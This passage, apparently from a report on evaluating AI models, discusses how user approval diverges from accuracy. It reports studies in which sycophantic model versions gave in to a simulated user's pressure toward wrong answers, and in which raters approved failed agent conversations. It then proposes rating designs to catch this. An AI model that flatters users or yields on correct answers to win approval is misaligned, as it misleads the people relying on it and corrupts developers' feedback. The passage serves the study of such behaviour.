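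*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* suggests that users' ratings don't always reflect what they think. In that 2025 study, people rated a model and answered open questions about it in an interview. Their ratings were more lenient than their answers and only weakly related to them. A developer that collects ratings from users should therefore ask at least some of them to explain their ratings.

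*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared approval with accuracy in a newer model, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. Each version answered factual questions, and then a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The "objective" version ended with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. All four scored 53% to 54% on ordinary test questions without such pressure, so the instructions had mainly changed how readily each version gave in to pressure.

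The researchers also randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions. Besides the low ratings for respect described earlier, the objective version received lower ratings than the ordinary version for satisfaction (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Ratings for the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, but these two versions also differed widely in accuracy.

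Random assignment makes the differences in approval credible. But the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinions, so nobody in the study rated a wrong answer more highly than a correct one. The objective version may also have been less warm, since the instructions did not vary agreement and tone separately. In a second experiment, the versions gave 198 people feedback on their emails, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version people had used. To connect approval with accuracy, users would need to rate the factual replies, as in the four-group design.

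*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) comes closest to testing what an answer key adds when the raters are strangers. Three people read 150 customer-service conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. Automatic checks, mostly of the records in the company's database, showed whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Of the conversations the readers rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating gave almost no information about success. Between a randomly chosen successful conversation and a randomly chosen failed one, the readers would favour the successful one only about 44% of the time.

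These readers agreed well with each other, at 0.79 on the measure Svikhnushina and Pu used. High agreement among strangers therefore doesn't show that they are right. Asking about clarity, respect or helpfulness instead of satisfaction didn't help either.

An AI judge that was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions did much better. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it judged. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the improvement more to the evidence than to the judge's ability, since a similar model without that evidence could not distinguish successful conversations from failed ones. But the two judges also had different instructions, and only the better one was told to consider first whether the agent had resolved the task, so the test doesn't show how much the evidence alone contributed.

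Even the better judge had trouble with close decisions. It ranked 25 agent configurations almost as the automatic checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two configurations had nearly the same success rate, it chose the worse one 31% of the time. Developers usually face such close decisions when they compare successive versions of an assistant.

### When to collect both ratings

A developer should collect both kinds of rating before it replaces one with the other in training, and before it releases a version because trial users liked it. Both are also worth collecting for subjects where users know things that aren't in the transcript. If a program can easily check the answer, a second set of ratings adds little information about correctness, though users can still report whether the reply helped them.

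The sample should consist of conversations that the developer picks at random, with the users' permission, because people who press thumbs up or down without being asked may not resemble the rest. Each user should rate her conversation soon after it ends, several strangers should rate the same transcript, and someone with an answer key should check a portion of them. The developer can then look for patterns like these:

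| User | Strangers | With the key | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The reply won over the person who asked, through tailoring, her stake in the answer or a relationship |
| High | Low | High | The strangers lacked information about what she needed, or disliked the style |
| Low | High | Low | She noticed an error that the transcript doesn't reveal |
| Low | High | High | The answer was correct but unwelcome, or didn't suit her |
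| High | High | Low | The content misled everyone who didn't have the key |

With ratings this noisy, one conversation that fits a row proves very little. The developer should count how often each pattern occurs and check that users differ from strangers more than strangers differ from one another. It should also compare users' and strangers' ratings for particular kinds of reply. If users rate replies that take their side 1.5 points higher than strangers do, but other replies only 0.2 points higher, users are probably giving those replies approval for taking their side that others wouldn't give.

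Reading the user's note can help with the second row. If strangers raise their ratings after learning what she wanted, the developer should give future raters that information. If they don't, the reply may have suited her taste. That is harmless if she wanted a casual tone, but less so if she wanted praise for a bad plan. For the first row, comparing ratings from new and long-term users shows whether a relationship is involved. For the last row, the developer needs the remedies for persuasive errors discussed earlier, because users and strangers have both failed in the same way.

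The check with the key is still needed when users and strangers agree. In the invented example, both groups rated the wrong replies well above the 4.2 that people who knew the answer gave them. A developer that looked only for disagreements would never send those replies to anyone with the key.

Averaging the user's rating with the strangers' would hide any disagreement between them. A reply that the user rates 9 and strangers rate 5 would look the same as one that everybody rates 7, and the developer would lose the evidence that the first reply had worked only on the person who asked.
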